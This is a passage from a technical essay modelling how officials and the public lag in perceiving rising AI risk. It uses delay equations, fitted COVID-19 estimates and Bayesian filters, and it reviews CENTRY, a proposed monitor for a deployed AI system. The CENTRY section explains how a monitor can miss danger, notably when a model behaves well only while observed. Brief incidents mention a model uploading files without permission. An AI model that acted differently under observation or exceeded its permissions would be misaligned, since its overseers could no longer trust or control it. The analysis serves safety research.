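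| First-order delay | 27 | 0.24% | 2.0% |
| Third-order delay | 30 | 0.31% | 2.6% |
| Fixed delay | 32 | 0.40% | 3.3% |

The delays all average 12 months but spread that time differently. Three months after a sudden jump in the evidence, a first-order perceiver has registered 22 percent of the jump, a third-order perceiver 4 percent, and a perceiver with a fixed delay none. As with reports that arrive at different speeds, the share registered early matters more when the hazard is growing. Two modelers who assume the same one-year average delay for officials could therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 in their estimates of the hazard at which officials act.

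The disagreement widens as growth speeds up. The next table shows the actual hazard as a multiple of perceived risk, again with an average delay of 12 months.

| Doubling time of the hazard | First-order | Third-order | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 months | 3.8 | 7.1 | 16 |

A modeler can use whichever form is convenient when the hazard grows slowly. But when the hazard doubles every three months, the choice of form matters more than most plausible errors in the average delay.

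Reporting delays and slow belief revision can also occur together, and their factors multiply. If evidence takes three months to arrive, about as long as news of the Medicare breach took to reach the prime minister's office, and officials then adjust their beliefs with a time constant of 12 months, the actual hazard when they act is 1.41 × 2.39 = 3.4 times the threshold.

### Alarm and forgetting

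The basic equation uses the same τ for bad news and good news. But people may become alarmed quickly and calm down slowly, or take a long time to become worried and then lose interest within weeks. A model can allow for either pattern by using one time constant for alarm, when the evidence is worse than the current estimate, and another for forgetting, when it is better.

In the running example, the forgetting constant has no effect because the hazard only rises and the evidence always indicates a higher hazard than decision-makers perceive. The constant matters when evidence comes in bursts. Suppose the evidence indicates a monthly hazard of 0.6 percent one month in six and zero in the other five, an average of 0.1 percent. Decision-makers with equal time constants for alarm and forgetting perceive 0.1 percent on average. If the time constant is three months for alarm and 12 months for forgetting,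 they perceive 0.26 percent on average. With the constants reversed, they perceive 0.03 percent. The evidence is identical in all three cases and correct on average, but unequal time constants turn its noise into a bias that averaging cannot remove.

Forgetting also determines whether the effects of separate incidents add up. With a forgetting constant of six months, decision-makers' alarm from one incident falls by half in about four months. If the next incident comes a year later, only 14 percent of the first alarm is left. If it came a month later, most of the first alarm would remain and add to the second.

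When people habituate to a risk, the same number of incidents alarms them less than it used to. This happens while evidence continues to arrive, whereas forgetting happens when it stops. In the equation, habituation multiplies E by a sensitivity that falls over time, while forgetting adds no multiplier to E.

### Overshoot and oscillation

So far the hazard has grown without any influence from the decision-makers. Once they act on it, a delay can make them overcorrect. Suppose that the hazard would stay constant if nobody acted, and let x be the gap between the actual hazard and the level that decision-makers accept. Each month they remove a share c of the gap as it stood L months ago:

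dx/dt = −c × x(t − L).

When the hazard has fallen to the accepted level, decision-makers are still reading reports from L months earlier, so they keep tightening the rules. Later they read reports from the strict period and relax the rules when the hazard is already rising again.

Whether these swings die out depends only on the product cL. They shrink if cL is below π/2, about 1.57, and grow if it is above. At the boundary, the gap swings with constant size, like x = cos(ωt), so the left side of the equation is −ω sin(ωt) and the right side is −c cos(ωt − ωL). If ωL equals π/2, a quarter of a cycle, the cosine on the right becomes sin(ωt), and the two sides match when ω = c. This gives cL = π/2, and a full swing takes four times the lag. If cL is below 1/e, about 0.37, the gap closes without overshooting.

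With a lag of 12 months, decision-makers can remove up to about 3 percent of the gap a month without overshooting. Above 13 percent a month, each swing is larger than the last. Shortening the lag to three months raises these limits to 12 and 52 percent. Faster information therefore allows a stronger response, and a government that responds strongly to old information may do worse than one that responds mildly.

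Whether the swings in this loop grow also depends on the shape of the delay. They always die out if perception follows a first-order delay instead of a fixed one, but with a third-order delay they grow once cτ exceeds 8/3, about 2.7. The fixed delay gives the worst result of the three, as it did for a growing hazard.

The equation treats gaps above and below the accepted level alike, although their consequences differ for AI. If restrictions push the hazard lower than necessary, a government can loosen them, but any period when the hazard is too high adds to the cumulative hazard, which no later correction can undo. The equation also assumes that decision-makers can lower the hazard as easily as they let it rise, which is doubtful once developers have published a dangerous model's weights.

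### A system dynamics model for pausing AI

In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, built a system dynamics model of AI governance, mainly for activists and policymakers. It has three layers. The reality layer contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These feed the perception layer, which contains present harms and future risks. Perception feeds the response layer, where public concern, activism and industry lobbying shape domestic and international regulation. Regulation then feeds back into the reality layer by limiting the growth of capabilities.

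Every variable ranges from 0 to 1. A capability level of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, where the team says many of the model's assumptions break down. The model also replaces separate incidents with a continuous incident rate. The team acknowledges that this is artificial, since public anger often follows headline events that occur at unpredictable times. How much this distorts the results depends on the perception equation, where a smooth rate and bursts with the same average produce the same average perception only if alarm and forgetting have equal time constants. In the example of the bad month in six, all three groups of decision-makers would perceive 0.1 percent under a smooth rate, whereas bursts led them to perceive anything from 0.03 to 0.26 percent.

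The team concluded that the path from capabilities to regulation has many steps, and that some of the signal is lost or delayed at each step. It therefore sees value in modest transparency laws if they shorten the government's response time. It considers amplification even more important. The public might react more strongly than an incident alone warrants, for instance because of what the incident implies about the future, and politicians might do more than the public demands. Either would make up for losses at other steps.

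A smaller companion model contains a self-reinforcing capacity and a limiter that grows in response to the gap between them. According to the team, the outcome depends on one ratio, the rate at which the gap turns into new limiter divided by the rate at which capacity accelerates. If the ratio is below 1, capacity keeps growing exponentially. At exactly 1 it grows linearly, and above 1 it levels off. All other variables change only the scale of the graph.

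Two simple equations reproduce this result. Let G be the gap, and let capacity grow at a × G and the limiter at b × G. The gap then changes at (a − b) × G. If b is larger than a, the gap shrinks, and capacity stops growing as the gap closes.

In these equations the limiter responds to the actual gap. Now let it respond to a perceived gap that follows the actual one with time constant τ. Trying a solution of the form exp(zt) gives

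τz² + (1 − aτ)z + (b − a) = 0.

Both solutions die away only if b is larger than a and aτ is less than 1. If capacity would double every six months without a limiter, a is 0.116 a month, so τ must be below 8.7 months. With a time constant of 12 months, no value of b stabilizes the system. The gap either keeps growing or swings more and more widely, because capacity grows too much before perception catches up. A first-order delay did not destabilize the earlier loop because the hazard there did not grow by itself. The team's ratio is still necessary for stopping growth, but it is not sufficient when perception lags.

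The full model lacks a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the parameters over reasonable ranges to check which conclusions still hold. The team postponed this because of limited time and software, and says that results which depend on precise settings would indicate an error in the model. Without the analysis, it is hard to support claims about which variables matter most, such as the team's suggestion that response speed and transparency are among those with the highest leverage. The outputs are also not independent evidence, because the team revised the model's logic whenever it produced an outcome they found implausible. They describe the model mainly as a way to make causal assumptions explicit and find gaps in them, and it is more useful for that than for forecasting.

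### Public trust and perceived controversy

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model how much people trust the AI systems that public institutions use and how intense they perceive the controversy around those systems to be. Both quantities are perceptions, and the model has no variable for the actual risk that the systems cause harm.

In each step, a person's trust depends on the trust of the people who influence them, on their own initial level of trust, and on perceived controversy. Controversy consists of a constant baseline plus a memory of the past. If M is the memory, T trust and S controversy, then

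M(t + 1) = γ × M(t) + α × T(t) + β × S(t).

γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the memory that remains after each step. β measures how strongly controversy leads to further controversy, and α measures how strongly trust affects controversy. Lai and colleagues assume that α is not negative, so more trust leads to more controversy. They reason that a failure attracts more attention when people expected the system to work well. They call this assumption a modeling choice and do not claim to have established it empirically.

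The memory in the trust model is a sum, whereas perceived risk in the basic equation is an average. If the evidence stays constant, perceived risk settles at the level of the evidence, however long τ is. With constant input, the memory settles at the input divided by 1 − γ, so a longer memory makes the controversy bigger as well as slower to fade. If γ is 0.9, one unit of input per step builds up to ten.

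The system is stable if a disturbance eventually dies out. In general, that depends on all the parameters together, and Lai and colleagues give an exact criterion. For example, if trust stays fixed, controversy depends only on its own past level. Each step then multiplies a disturbance by γ + β, so the disturbance dies out if γ + β is below 1. If 90 percent of the memory survives each step (γ = 0.9), a disturbance dies out when β is 0.05 but grows without limit when β is 0.15. This fits Lai and colleagues' finding that longer memory and stronger self-excitation both shrink the range of stable settings.

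They also conclude that a system with high public trust can be fragile and one with low trust stable, because whether a shock dies out depends only on the model's parameters, not on the shock's size. Stability in this sense does not measure whether the AI systems are fair or safe, since a public that ignored every scandal would also count as stable.

Like the AI Safety Camp model, the trust model by Lai and colleagues replaces separate events with a smooth intensity. Lai and colleagues can justify this better because their equations are linear, so the smooth version follows the exact average of a version with random events. But linearity also has a drawback, because the equations use the same coefficients whether trust is rising or falling, even though Lai and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that trust is far easier to destroy than to rebuild.

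For forecasts of catastrophe, the larger problem is that the trust model does not link perceived risk to actual risk. It can explain how alarm might spread or collapse for social reasons, but it cannot show whether the alarm is late. A modeler could add the link by making the baseline of controversy depend on the actual hazard. Neither the trust model nor the AI Safety Camp model has parameters estimated from data on how people perceive AI, and Lai and colleagues state that theirs still need empirical estimation.

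### Estimates from COVID-19

During COVID-19, researchers had daily data on both the danger and people's behavior, so they could try to fit perception equations to data. Their studies used different signals of danger, and not all of them estimated the quantities that matter most here.

Dönges, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Interplay between risk perception, behaviour, and COVID-19 spread*, assumed that people judge the risk by how many patients are in intensive care. Their perceived risk is a weighted average of past occupancy, with the most weight on the figure from about four days earlier. The weights follow a gamma distribution with shape 4 and a rate of 0.7 a day. (The paper swaps these two labels, but only this assignment produces the peak it describes.) This weighting is equivalent to a fourth-order delay averaging 5.7 days. They assumed a longer memory for the decision to get vaccinated,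 because people look further back when a choice has lasting effects.

These memory lengths are assumptions, but two other numbers come from data. In Romania, vaccination rates followed intensive-care occupancy most closely with a delay of 25 days (a correlation of 0.96), though the delay differed in other countries. In a German survey, people said they avoided private parties more as occupancy rose, but only until it reached 37 on the study's scale. The correlation between occupancy and caution fell from 0.81 in 2020 to 0.53 in 2021.

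Their simulations of the winter of 2021–22 also show an overshoot. Strict rules kept infections low, so people felt safe and fewer got vaccinated. When the rules ended in March, a larger wave followed.

Omori, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility*, did fit the lag. They used reported cases from seven regions in 2020, before new variants complicated the picture. In their model, people's precautions reduce transmission by

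m × Jⁿ / (Aⁿ + Jⁿ),

where J is the number of cases reported some days earlier, m the largest possible reduction, and n the sharpness of the response. A is the number of cases at which people reach half their maximum caution. It rises with the total number of cases so far, which represents habituation. The model has one lag for the public's response to reported cases and another for government policy to show an effect. It accounts separately for the time between infection and report.

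| Region | Lag of public behavior, days (99% interval) | Lag of policy, days (99% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | 1 (1–1) | 4 (3–3) |
| Tokyo | 2 (1–1) | 1 (1–1) |
| Hong Kong | 15 (1–15) | 16 (1–28) |
| Florida | 16 (14–14) | 28 (28–28) |
| Qatar | 23 (12–20) | 28 (28–28) |
| Victoria, Australia | 29 (27–29) | 1 (1–1) |
| England | 55 (54–57) | 3 (3–5) |

Several best estimates lie outside their own intervals. Omori and colleagues explain that the data cannot easily separate the two lags, and that doing so takes data over several distinct waves. The public and the government react to the same case numbers, so a longer lag for one and a shorter lag for the other can fit about equally well. The policy lag of exactly 28 days in two regions may also mean that the fitting procedure ran into a limit.

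England's lag of 55 days may reflect something else that changed that year. The fit combines the lag with an almost on-off response that reduces transmission by at most 17 percent, so the English probably did not need eight weeks to notice the pandemic. The habituation estimates also vary. In England, once the epidemic was under way, A was about 0.4 percent of all cases so far. In Florida, New York and Victoria, the best estimate of habituation was practically zero, although the interval for New York is also compatible with a real effect.

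Heinlein and De Domenico (2023), in *Unraveling the role of adapting risk perception during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied habituation directly using Google's data on visits to shops and leisure venues in nine European countries. In their model, the share of people taking precautions rises with reported cases and falls as people stop taking them, each at its own rate, much like the separate constants for alarm and forgetting. The sensitivity to cases is also multiplied by (t + 1)^a, where t is the number of days since 1 March 2020 and a is negative if people habituate and zero if they don't.

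The model followed the first wave of reduced mobility closely in all nine countries and captured the general course of the second. For most countries the fitted parameters changed little when the researchers moved the end date by a month. In one of their main simulations they set a to −1.5, which means that cases must be about 30 times as high on day 300 as on day 30 for people to adopt precautions at the same rate. This 30-fold difference illustrates how much the response to cases can weaken and is not an estimate for any country. The model leaves out government rules, and the researchers attribute part of its mismatch with the German data to new restrictions in December.

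Declining sensitivity can be reasonable. Heinlein and De Domenico note that people may have seen that they had not been infected, or that precautions worked less well than they had hoped. Mobility data cannot show whether sensitivity declined because of fatigue or because of this kind of learning.

Ward, Deardon and Schmidt (2025), in *Multivariable Behavioral Change Modeling of Epidemics in the Presence of Undetected Infections*, asked which evidence people respond to. Their "alarm" depends on 30-day averages of reported cases and deaths, with a weight for each. They fixed the 30 days in advance and used simulated epidemics to test whether they could recover the weights. They did so reasonably well when the model itself generated the deaths, though their estimates tended to overstate the importance of cases. When they added hospitalizations as a third signal, all three moved so closely together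 that the researchers could not separate their effects.

Ward and colleagues also simulated epidemics in which only 25 percent of infections were detected. Ignoring the undetected infections barely changed the estimated rate of spread, because the undercount was constant and so did not affect growth. Real detection was less stable, and the outside estimates they used for Miami put detection in Florida at 12 percent in the first wave and 34 percent in the second.

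### From epidemics to AI

The fitted lags are days or weeks long, and it is not clear how to convert them for AI. If they are kept in days, even the 55-day lag for England would raise the hazard at action in the running example by less than a quarter. But the lags come from an epidemic that initially doubled every two and a half days, with the parameters Heinlein and De Domenico use. If lags are instead scaled by doubling time, the 5.7-day memory that Dönges and colleagues assumed becomes about 14 months in the running example. There is no evidence that officials become proportionally slower when a danger grows more slowly, so neither conversion gives a usable value of τ for AI.

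The COVID-19 models describe millions of people deciding whether to go to a restaurant, each of whom could act alone and on the same day, whereas a few officials and executives make most decisions about AI and need laws, budgets or the agreement of competitors to act. COVID-19 cases were also instances of the danger people were trying to avoid, but a model that uploads a file without permission is at most a sign of a different and much larger danger, and people may disagree about whether it is even that.

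The difficulties in estimating the parameters are more likely to carry over to AI. Separating the public's lag from the policy lag required several waves with hundreds of daily observations, and it still failed in some regions. For AI, there are only a few known incidents from 2026 with usable dates, and there has not yet been a complete wave. Test results, incident counts and researchers' warnings may also rise together, as cases and deaths did, which would make it hard to tell which of them influenced officials. The detection probability can change too, as it did when OpenAI's August review found older incidents.

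Habituation is worth including in a model of AI risk even without a numerical estimate of it, because its form can determine whether decision-makers ever act. Suppose that in the running example sensitivity falls with time as (t + 1)^a, with t in months, and perception is otherwise immediate. With an exponent of −0.5, decision-makers act at about month 36 instead of month 20, and the probability that a catastrophe has already happened by then is 5 percent. With an exponent of −1, they act at about month 55, and the probability is 38 percent. They eventually act in both cases because exponential growth eventually exceeds any power of time.

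If people instead habituate to the total number of incidents so far, as in the model by Omori and colleagues, they may never act. When incidents grow exponentially, the total grows at the same rate, so new incidents stay a constant share of it. With a doubling time of six months, each day's incidents are about 0.38 percent of the total. In the model fitted to English data, the public would reach half its maximum caution at 0.4 percent, so its caution would stay below half however many incidents occurred. The two percentages are close by coincidence, but the mechanism does not depend on this. Such a public responds to how fast incidents are growing and gets used to any steady rate of growth.

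## Bayesian updating from noisy evidence

In a Bayesian model, the quality of the evidence determines how fast an observer revises their estimate of risk. In models of gradual adjustment, the modeler chooses that speed, so these models cannot explain why officials would close 8 percent of the gap between their estimate and the evidence each month instead of 40 percent. A Bayesian observer starts with a prior, which is a belief about how likely each level of risk is. When evidence arrives, the observer gives more weight to the levels of risk that made this evidence likely. The updated belief, called the posterior, becomes the prior for the next round.

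Economists and engineers call it signal extraction when an observer estimates a changing hidden quantity from noisy evidence. The observer sees only the evidence, and has to decide how much of each change in it reflects a change in the risk and how much is noise.

### The Kalman filter

The standard tool for signal extraction is the Kalman filter, which navigation systems use to track a vehicle's position from imperfect measurements. Applied to AI risk, it works best on the logarithm of the hazard, because the hazard cannot be negative and tends to change by percentages. Let x be the natural logarithm of the monthly hazard, and suppose that a report arrives every quarter. The simplest model is

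x(t) = x(t − 1) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t).

Here w is the quarter's random change in risk, with mean zero and variance q, so risk follows a random walk. The evidence y is the actual log hazard x plus noise v, which has mean zero and variance r. For example, y might be the log hazard that an analyst infers from the quarter's incidents and test results. The observer knows q and r but never sees x.

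If m is the observer's estimate of x, each report changes it by

m(t) = m(t − 1) + K × [y(t) − m(t − 1)].

The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between the evidence and what the observer expected, and K is the gain, as before. Suppose the observer currently estimates a hazard of 0.10 percent a month and a new report indicates 0.20 percent. The estimate rises to 0.13 percent with a gain of 0.39 and to 0.11 percent with a gain of 0.18.

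To choose K, the observer keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is. Let P be its variance after the last report. By the next report the risk may have moved, so the variance has grown to V = P + q. The surprise then has variance V + r, of which V comes from uncertainty about the risk and r from noise. The best gain is the first part as a share of the total:

K = V / (V + r).

After the report, the variance falls to (1 − K) × V, and the cycle repeats. An observer who starts out knowing nothing accepts the first report completely. If the noise variance is four times the variance of quarterly changes in risk, the gain in the first five quarters is 1, 0.56, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.40. It then settles at 0.39. TU Berlin's *Steady-State Kalman Filter and the DARE*, a set of interactive course notes, shows that the variance approaches the same final value whether it starts too high or too low. Setting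 V equal to its own value one quarter later gives V² = qV + qr, so

V = [q + √(q² + 4qr)] / 2.

The steady gain K depends only on the ratio of r to q. With a ratio of 4, V is 2.56q and K is 2.56 / 6.56 = 0.39. With a ratio of 25, V is 5.52q and K is 5.52 / 30.52 = 0.18.

### How noise creates lag

In this model, evidence arrives on time and the observer uses it as well as possible. If the risk follows a random walk, the estimate is too high as often as it is too low. But if the risk rises steadily and the observer does not expect it to, the estimate is almost always too low.

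Suppose the log hazard rises by g every quarter, and let e be the gap between the actual log hazard and the estimate just after a report. By the next report, the gap has grown to e + g. The observer closes a share K of it, which leaves (1 − K) × (e + g). The gap stops changing when this equals e, so

e = g × (1 − K) / K.

The estimate therefore trails the actual hazard by (1 − K)/K quarters of growth. The lag is 1.56 quarters (4.7 months) with a gain of 0.39 and 4.5 quarters (13.6 months) with a gain of 0.18. Just before the next report, it is three months longer in both cases.

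In the running example, the hazard doubles every six months, so it grows by a factor of 1.41 each quarter. Suppose the observer takes this as a typical quarterly change. If the noise variance is four times the variance of the quarterly change, a typical report is off by a factor of 2. If it is 25 times as large, a typical report is off by a factor of 5.7. The following table shows what happens if decision-makers act when their estimate reaches 0.1 percent a month. It leaves out the wait between reports and random errors in the estimate.

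| A typical report is off by a factor of | Noise variance relative to quarterly changes in risk | Gain K | Lag | Actual monthly hazard when they act | Probability of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 0 | 1 | 0 months | 0.10% | 0.8% |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.62 | 1.9 months | 0.12% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.39 | 4.7 months | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| 5.7 | 25 | 0.18 | 13.6 months | 0.48% | 4.0% |

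Decision-makers could avoid the lag by fully accepting every report, but with the noisiest evidence their estimate would then be off by a factor of 5.7 in a typical quarter. The gain of 0.18 reduces the random error to a factor of about 1.7. That equals almost five months of growth in either direction, so chance can still make them act considerably earlier or later.

A modeler who switches to logarithms for convenience makes decision-makers slower to perceive risk, even if the time constant stays the same. A first-order delay averaging 12 months, applied to the hazard itself, let the actual hazard reach 2.4 times the threshold before the perceived hazard crossed it. If decision-makers smooth the logarithm with the same average delay, the actual hazard reaches 4 times the threshold, as with a fixed delay. The lag is longer because recent high values raise an average of logarithms less than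 an average of hazards.

Uncertainty partly offsets this. The filter estimates the median of the possible hazards, but the chance of a catastrophe next month depends on the mean. The mean is higher because the hazard could be far above the median but not equally far below it. In the noisiest row of the table, the mean is about 31 percent higher than the median. Decision-makers who use the mean perceive more risk because their evidence is poor, and they act about two months earlier.

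### Estimating the trend as well

The estimate lags because the reports are noisy and the observer does not expect growth. If the observer knows the growth rate g and adds it to the estimate each quarter before reading the report, the lag disappears even though K is unchanged. A real observer has to estimate the growth rate from the same noisy reports.

A larger Kalman filter does this with two gains, using one to revise the estimated level of risk after each surprise and the other to revise the estimated growth rate. If the noise variance is again four times that of quarterly changes in risk, and the observer expects the growth rate to drift by a tenth as much per quarter as the level does, the gain for the level is 0.44, slightly higher than before, and the gain for the growth rate is only 0.04. When risk grows steadily, repeated upward surprises raise the estimated growth rate until the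 surprises average zero and the estimated level no longer trails the true one.

A lag returns when growth speeds up. If the doubling time falls from six months to three, this observer keeps extrapolating the old rate and after a year underestimates the hazard by a factor of 1.4. The error then shrinks slowly. An observer who ignores the trend would end up underestimating the hazard by a factor of 3. Extrapolation is therefore a large improvement even when the growth rate changes, although it would overestimate the hazard by a similar factor of 1.4 if growth suddenly stopped.

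The observer also needs time to learn that there is a trend. Suppose the hazard doubles exactly every six months, and an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of the reports. The estimated slope exceeds twice its standard error after six quarterly reports if a typical report is off by a factor of 2, and after 11 reports if it is off by a factor of 5.7. Those 11 reports cover two and a half years, and by the last one the hazard has been above the threshold for about ten months. Evidence too noisy to show the level of risk promptly is also too noisy to show the trend in time. The analyst may be able to learn the growth rate elsewhere, for example from measurements of AI capabilities, but that requires a further assumption about how capabilities translate into risk.

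### Counting incidents

The Kalman filter suits evidence that can take any value, but incidents are counts, often small ones, and the logarithm is undefined for a quarter with zero incidents. The usual model for counts is the Gamma-Poisson model, which assumes that incidents happen independently at an unknown average rate of λ per month. The observer's belief about λ follows a gamma distribution with shape a, rate b and mean a/b.

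Updating this belief takes only addition. After n incidents in T months, the shape becomes a + n and the rate becomes b + T, so the new estimate is

(a + n) / (b + T).

A gamma prior with shape *a* and rate *b* acts like earlier experience of *a* incidents in *b* months. Suppose an official's prior has shape 1 and rate 24 months, as if one incident had happened in the past two years. The initial estimate is 1/24, or 0.04 a month. If three incidents then happen in six months, the observed rate is 0.5 a month, but the official's estimate rises only to 4/30, or 0.13 a month.

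The estimate again moves only part of the way toward the observed rate. The weight on that rate, called the gain, is T / (b + T) = 6/30 = 0.2. The official is also still unsure, with 90 percent of the posterior between 0.05 and 0.26. Even the upper end of this range is only about half the observed rate.

Before the incidents, the official's model gave three or more incidents in six months a probability of 0.8 percent. A result this unlikely is a reason to doubt the model as well as to update within it. The prior may have been too optimistic, the rate may have recently jumped, or a single search may have uncovered several old incidents at once, as OpenAI's August review did. The formula does not test for these possibilities because it assumes that the incidents are independent and the rate is constant.

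Because the model assumes a constant rate, it counts every past month as much as the latest one and falls further and further behind when incidents are growing. If the actual rate starts at the official's initial estimate and doubles every six months, the official perceives about a fifth of it after two years and an eighth after four. The usual remedy is to discount old evidence. If the official multiplies both the shape and rate parameters by 11/12 every month before adding the new data, the rate parameter settles at 12 months and the gain at 1/12, or 8 percent a month, the same as in the earlier model with a 12-month time constant.

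### Silence as evidence

The same formula applies when no incidents occur. If the official with the initial estimate of 0.04 hears of no incidents for 24 months, the shape remains 1 and the rate becomes 48. The estimate falls to 1/48, or about 0.02, half its initial value. Halving it again would take another 48 months without incidents. Discounting old evidence helps officials notice a rise in incidents, but it also makes them complacent sooner. With a discount of 1/12 a month, the estimate falls by 78 percent in the same 24 months.

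Silence should reassure an observer more if they would have expected many reports had the danger been real. If people detect and report only a quarter of incidents, 24 silent months count as only six, and the estimate falls by 20 percent instead of 50 percent. Reporting delays have a similar effect. If every report takes a year to arrive, the last 12 months of silence provide no information, and the estimate falls by a third.

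The detection probability is usually unknown too, and silence is evidence about it. Suppose the official thinks the reporting system is equally likely to catch every incident or none. Under the prior, a working system had a 50 percent chance of staying silent for 24 months, while a broken one was certain to. After 24 months of silence, the probability that the system works therefore falls from one half to one third. The estimated incident rate falls by only 17 percent, because the silence mostly suggests that the reporting is broken.

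The Medicare breach of 2026 shows that a lack of reported incidents can be uninformative. The breach happened in June, but an official who counted July as a month without incidents would have lowered the estimated risk. A lack of reports is also weak evidence when the systems have changed, since two years without reported incidents involving older models are little evidence about the safety of a model released last month. It is even weaker when the companies that would have to report an incident have reasons not to.

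The absence of a catastrophe is the weakest evidence about the level of risk. An observer might give equal probability to monthly hazards of 0.01 percent and 0.1 percent. The probability of surviving 24 months is 99.8 percent under the first hazard and 97.6 percent under the second, so surviving that long should lower the observer's probability of the higher hazard only from 50 to 49.5 percent. Modelers therefore rely on smaller incidents, but they then need to know how many incidents happen for every catastrophe, and no data exist on that ratio.

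### Why observers with the same evidence disagree

Observers can update correctly on the same incidents and still reach different estimates. Suppose incidents happen at a steady 0.5 a month and three observers count all of them. The open-minded observer uses the earlier prior, with shape 1 and rate 24. The confident optimist starts from the same estimate but holds it ten times as firmly, with shape 10 and rate 240. The pessimist starts from an estimate of one incident a month, with shape 10 and rate 10.

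| Months of evidence | Incidents so far | Open-minded observer | Confident optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 120 | 60 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

All three estimates approach 0.5, but after ten years the optimist still perceives less than half the actual rate. The open-minded observer and the optimist started with the same estimate, so a survey of their best estimates alone would not have shown that the optimist would react much more slowly.

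Differences in starting points fade faster if observers believe that the risk keeps changing. If two observers use the Kalman filter with the same gain K, each report reduces the difference between their log estimates by a fraction K. Estimates that start a factor of 10 apart are a factor of 1.4 apart after a year if the gain is 0.39, and a factor of 2.8 apart if it is 0.18. So if people who have followed AI closely for many years remain far apart, different starting points do not fully explain the gap, unless they held their initial views very firmly.

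Disagreement lasts longer when people interpret the evidence differently. Suppose two observers each give a 10 percent probability to the hazard being high. The first thinks an incident such as an unauthorized file upload is four times as likely when the hazard is high as when it is low, so one incident raises this observer's estimate to 31 percent, and five independent ones raise it to 99 percent. The second thinks such incidents are equally likely either way, and stays at 10 percent however many happen. More such incidents therefore widen the gap between their estimates. Services Australia and the prime minister may have disagreed over the Medicare breach partly for this reason.

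Surveys show the resulting differences but not their cause. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 risks, from biased systems to the collapse of civilization. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI development. The two groups ranked the types of risk similarly, and both considered existential risks less likely but more harmful than economic or ethical ones.

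The experts had published at leading machine learning conferences, but only 120 of the about 8,000 the team contacted agreed to take part, so they may not be typical. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the experts were complacent, perhaps because they have a stake in the technology, or the voters were alarmist. A single round of answers also cannot show whether the groups differ in their priors, the evidence they have seen or how they interpret it. This distinction matters to a modeler because better reporting would bring the groups' views closer only if they interpret the reports in roughly the same way.

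### CENTRY: a filter for a single AI system

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) applies signal extraction directly to AI risk. It proposes software that monitors one deployed AI system, continually estimates its risk and adjusts the system when the estimate gets too high. The software would perform the same inference that decision-makers attempt informally, but it is not a model of how governments perceive risk.

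CENTRY observes the monitored system's inputs and actions, along with CENTRY's own past interventions. It cannot observe the risks or anything inside the system, including the internal states, parameters and safeguards. Banerjee and Raju divide the risks among the system's datasets, hardware and models, and assume that these three risks change slowly. A fourth hidden variable tracks the fast changes of ordinary interaction, so that one odd exchange need not count as a change in risk.

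At each step, CENTRY predicts the next interaction and measures the surprise of the actual one as the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to it. It then updates its beliefs about the hidden variables and uses them to compute a risk rating between 0 and 1 for each of the three components. If a rating exceeds its limit, CENTRY intervenes, for example by blocking a data source or requiring human approval. Surprise does not count as risk by itself, since whether an answer was expected does not determine whether it is harmful.

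In Banerjee and Raju's worked example, an AI assistant answers clinicians' questions about medicines, usually cautiously. It then states, without citing a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring when taken together. CENTRY had given this type of answer a probability of 4 percent. CENTRY rates the dataset risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives another confident answer. The predicted rating then falls to about 0.02. Banerjee and Raju chose these numbers, including the belief that produces the 0.977, to illustrate the mechanism, and they do not test CENTRY on a real system.

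The paper on CENTRY proves 28 theorems about it. For a single component whose risk follows a random walk, the formula for the remaining uncertainty implies the same gains as before, 0.39 and 0.18. The most important safety result is that all three actual risks, not just their ratings, stay within their limits over a chosen number of steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This requires CENTRY's estimated probabilities of exceeding the limits to be calibrated, meaning that they understate the true probabilities by no more than a known margin. CENTRY must also have interventions available that keep these estimates low enough.

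Calibration is hard to establish. Suppose an operator accepts a 5 percent chance that any of the three risks exceeds its limit within ten steps. Dividing that chance evenly allows each risk a probability of 0.17 percent at each step, and the calibration margin has to fit within that. To show with 95 percent confidence that an event has a probability below 0.17 percent, an auditor needs about 1,800 independent cases in which it never happened. For 1,000 steps, the auditor needs about 180,000. An operator might collect that many cases for faulty medical answers, where experts can later check who was right, but nobody can do this for catastrophes.

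A related theorem shows that the probability of the actual risk exceeding its limit is at most the sum of two probabilities: that the rating exceeds its own limit, and that the rating is within its limit while the actual risk is not. CENTRY can control the first by intervening, but the second, the rate of dangerous false negatives, has to come from outside data. If a model behaves well while under observation, this rate could be high even though every rating looks safe.

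The detection-delay theorem puts an upper limit on the expected number of steps before the rating crosses its threshold after a lasting increase in risk. It would be the most useful theorem for modeling observation lag, but its proof assumes that the filter is given the change and its size from the moment the change happens. The theorem therefore leaves out the time needed to recognize that something has changed, which was the main source of delay for the Kalman observer who did not expect growth.

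Another theorem shows that if two copies of CENTRY start with different beliefs and see the same interactions, their beliefs converge at a geometric rate, provided that the influence of past hidden risks fades over time and no observation pushes the two beliefs further apart. Both copies also use the same model of how risk produces evidence, so the result does not cover people who interpret the same incident differently.

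Banerjee and Raju acknowledge most of these limits and suggest ways to test the system. One is to deliberately degrade a single component, for instance by lowering data quality, and measure how long the matching rating takes to change. This would give an actual detection lag, though only for one system and for faults the experimenters know how to create.

### Estimating the gain from forecast revisions

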